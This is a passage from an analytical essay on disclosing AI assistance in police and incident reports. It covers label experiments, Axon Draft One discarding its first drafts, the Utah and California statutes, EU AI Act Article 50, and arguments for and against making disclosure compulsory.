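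Studies of news headlines fit this argument. Spearing and colleagues cite two in which people rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate whether or not they were true. Wang and colleagues cite one of these, by Altay and Gilardi, in which people were sceptical even of headlines that humans had written, because they took the label to mean that AI had done all the work. Readers could make the same mistake about a police report that an officer has largely rewritten.

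A label could still help readers tell accurate text from inaccurate text by prompting them to check it, as hedged answers did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. None of the three label experiments measured whether readers checked.

Marking the AI's passages helps readers only a little in judging which claims to trust. Suppose the model wrote 60 of a report's claims and the officer wrote 40. If 15% of the model's claims and 5% of the officer's are wrong, the report contains 9 false claims from the model and 2 from the officer. A reader who trusts the officer's claims more, and has nothing else to go on, would separate true claims from false ones with an AUC of only about 0.62, even though the model's error rate is three times the officer's. If their error rates were equal, the marking would not help the reader rank claims. But the Arizona court commissioner, who asked whose statements he was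 reading, could have seen that from the marking.

### The cost of admitting to AI use

If a label makes people believe a text less, the author has a reason to leave it off. There is little direct evidence on authors. Wang and colleagues measured belief in an article, which the label lowered by about 4% of the scale. Spearing and colleagues' articles named either a person or ChatGPT as the author, never a person who admitted to using ChatGPT. An author who only had help with editing may have little reason to hide it, since readers in Akpinar and colleagues' study trusted openly AI-edited abstracts about as much as human ones.

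Disclosing AI use can have much worse consequences for police. Prosecutors in King County refuse any narrative that they know involved AI, and the Arizona commissioner released a suspect after reading a report with an AI notice at the end. An officer who says nothing runs little risk, since experienced supervisors could not tell which reports AI had helped write. Some departments seem to see publicity as a problem. After a public records request about AI-written reports, an administrator at the police department in Frederick, Colorado, wrote to the supplier, "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them."

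When disclosure is voluntary, a missing label is weak evidence that a report was written without AI. If officers use AI for 60 reports out of 100 and disclose it in half of those, 30 of the 70 unlabelled reports (43%) also involve AI.

### The drafts that Draft One did not keep

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, revealed the Frederick email after investigating Draft One in 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals. EFF found that the tool saved neither its first draft nor any later version. Officers copied the text into the police report, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. If an officer generated several drafts from one recording, nobody could later check whether they differed.

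At a round table on the product, an Axon manager said, "we don't store the original draft and that's by design". He said the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors, meaning more material they might have to hand over. Another executive argued that an officer using a word processor doesn't have to save every version either.

EFF argues that a Draft One report has two sources, the company's software and the officer, and that the first draft is the only evidence of what each contributed. This seems a better argument than the word processor comparison, which is partly right because an officer's discarded sentences usually reveal little. In December 2025, EFF added that an officer whose testimony contradicts a passage in her report could blame the AI for it. Without the first draft, this would be hard to disprove.

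The logs Axon provided recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but little else. Departments could not export a list of the reports that involved Draft One. Axon had an internal list, and it exported the data for Frederick when the department was struggling to answer a journalist's request. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to find their Draft One reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required a disclosure sentence in each report and could search for the words "Draft One". A label can therefore be very useful to an auditor even if it does little for the reader of a single report.

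EFF slightly overstates the problem when it concludes that there was "no meaningful way to audit" the tool. A department can compare finished reports with the footage and count the errors, but it could not tell whether the officer or the AI had made them, or how many others the officer had already corrected.

### The law in Utah and California

Two American states passed laws on AI-assisted police reports in 2025. The table compares the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with California's *Penal Code section 13663*, which Senate Bill 524 created. The governor of California signed the bill on 10 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*.

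| | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 7 May 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Label | A disclaimer that the report contains AI-generated content | A fixed sentence and the name of every AI program used |
| What the officer certifies | That she has read and reviewed the report for accuracy | That she has reviewed it and its facts are true and correct |
| First draft | No requirement | The agency keeps it for as long as the official report |
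| Audit trail | No requirement | Who used the AI, and any footage it used |

California's fixed disclosure sentence is "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The same sentence applies whether an officer accepted the AI draft unread or rewrote it line by line. Neither state requires agencies to mark which passages the AI wrote, though in California someone with both the AI draft and the final report can work out which sentences came from the draft.

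Unlike the certificate in the Arizona case, the California certificate covers the facts themselves. But an officer can still sign it from memory, and the draft may have changed that memory.

The California law also has gaps. It only requires agencies to keep the first draft, so an officer could generate a second and work from that. Its definition of AI covers tools that draft reports from camera recordings or from an officer's dictation. An officer who types notes into a general chatbot might fall outside it, whereas Utah's law applies to any generative AI. The California section also sets no penalty for leaving out the label, while Utah requires agencies to warn staff that breaking the policy can lead to discipline.

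Legislators weakened the bill somewhat before passing it. The July 2025 version required the AI program to keep an audit trail for any draft, interim or final report. The final law gives that duty to the agency, and the California Legislature's *SB 524*, a later analysis, notes that amendments narrowed the audit requirements. But the final law limits what a supplier may do with police data.

EFF argued in July 2025 that Draft One could not comply with the bill because the tool kept no drafts. An agency might be able to comply by saving its own copy of the draft before the officer starts editing. It is unclear how Axon and its California customers have handled the requirement since January.

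### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that uses AI to generate or alter text must disclose this if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. The page also says disclosure is expected to help people "calibrate their trust", but the label experiments give only limited support for this.

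Companies that supply AI systems have a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in the output. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, and EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* explains that suppliers whose systems were on the market before 2 August have until 2 December to add the marks. These marks do not replace the visible label, which readers must be able to see without special tools.

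Most readers of incident reports will never see an Article 50 label. The European Commission's (2026) full guidelines, issued in July, exclude a consultant's advice to a client and documents that circulate only inside an organisation. A two-page summary of a break-in for managers would therefore need no label. A police report that goes only to prosecutors and a court probably would not need one either, but a company's public account of the same break-in could well need one. Uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are also exempt, and the Commission gives the example of an AI-written police warning about terrorism.

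The main exception is for text that has undergone human review or editorial control, if a person or organisation also takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the European Commission's standard for review, someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar doesn't count, and neither does a review by another AI system. If a company's staff approve a report and then ask a model to rewrite parts of it, the exception no longer applies.

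This exception could make the European label more informative than the American ones. In California, the label goes on every AI-assisted report, even those an officer checked carefully. In the EU, a publisher that has checked the facts can leave the label off, so a label should often mean that nobody checked them. But readers can't see the review, so they have to trust the publisher's word that it took place, and they can't tell how many errors it missed.

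### Whether disclosure should be compulsory

Supporters of compulsory disclosure argue mainly from fairness and accountability. In a California State Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored SB 524, argues that due process requires transparency because police narratives too often become "the default truth". A defence lawyer who doesn't know that AI wrote part of a report can't ask how the officer checked it. A legal duty also helps honest officers, who would otherwise be at a disadvantage to colleagues who didn't disclose.

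Critics of labels have reasonable arguments too. Wang and colleagues warn that labels could undermine trust in accurate text and make unlabelled text seem more reliable than it is. Ibrahim and colleagues fear that warnings may lead lawmakers to think they have dealt with a problem that the warnings barely affect. Labels also become less useful as AI becomes common, because readers can't use them to tell reports apart once nearly every report has one.

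Police chiefs' and officers' associations opposed the California bill. Its author, Senator Arreguín, answered concerns about the bill's burden by listing features that he said suppliers already offered: a footer, the program's name, an audit trail and saved recordings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his list, which omits the first draft. Axon had chosen not to keep first drafts.

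The objections to labels apply much less to keeping drafts. A saved draft does not lower anyone's trust in an accurate report, and it stays useful however common AI becomes. Axon worries that drafts would give the defence extra material, which is a real drawback for prosecutors. The law partly addresses this by not counting a draft as the officer's statement, so a lawyer could not treat an error the officer removed as something the officer had said.

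Saved AI drafts help only if someone compares them with the final reports and the footage. A department could do this for a random sample each month. If those drafts contained 40 errors and officers had corrected 30, the department would know that its officers catch about three-quarters of the tool's mistakes, and it could publish how many remain per report. That figure would give a prosecutor who has only the report a better starting point for deciding how much to trust it than any statement that AI was involved.
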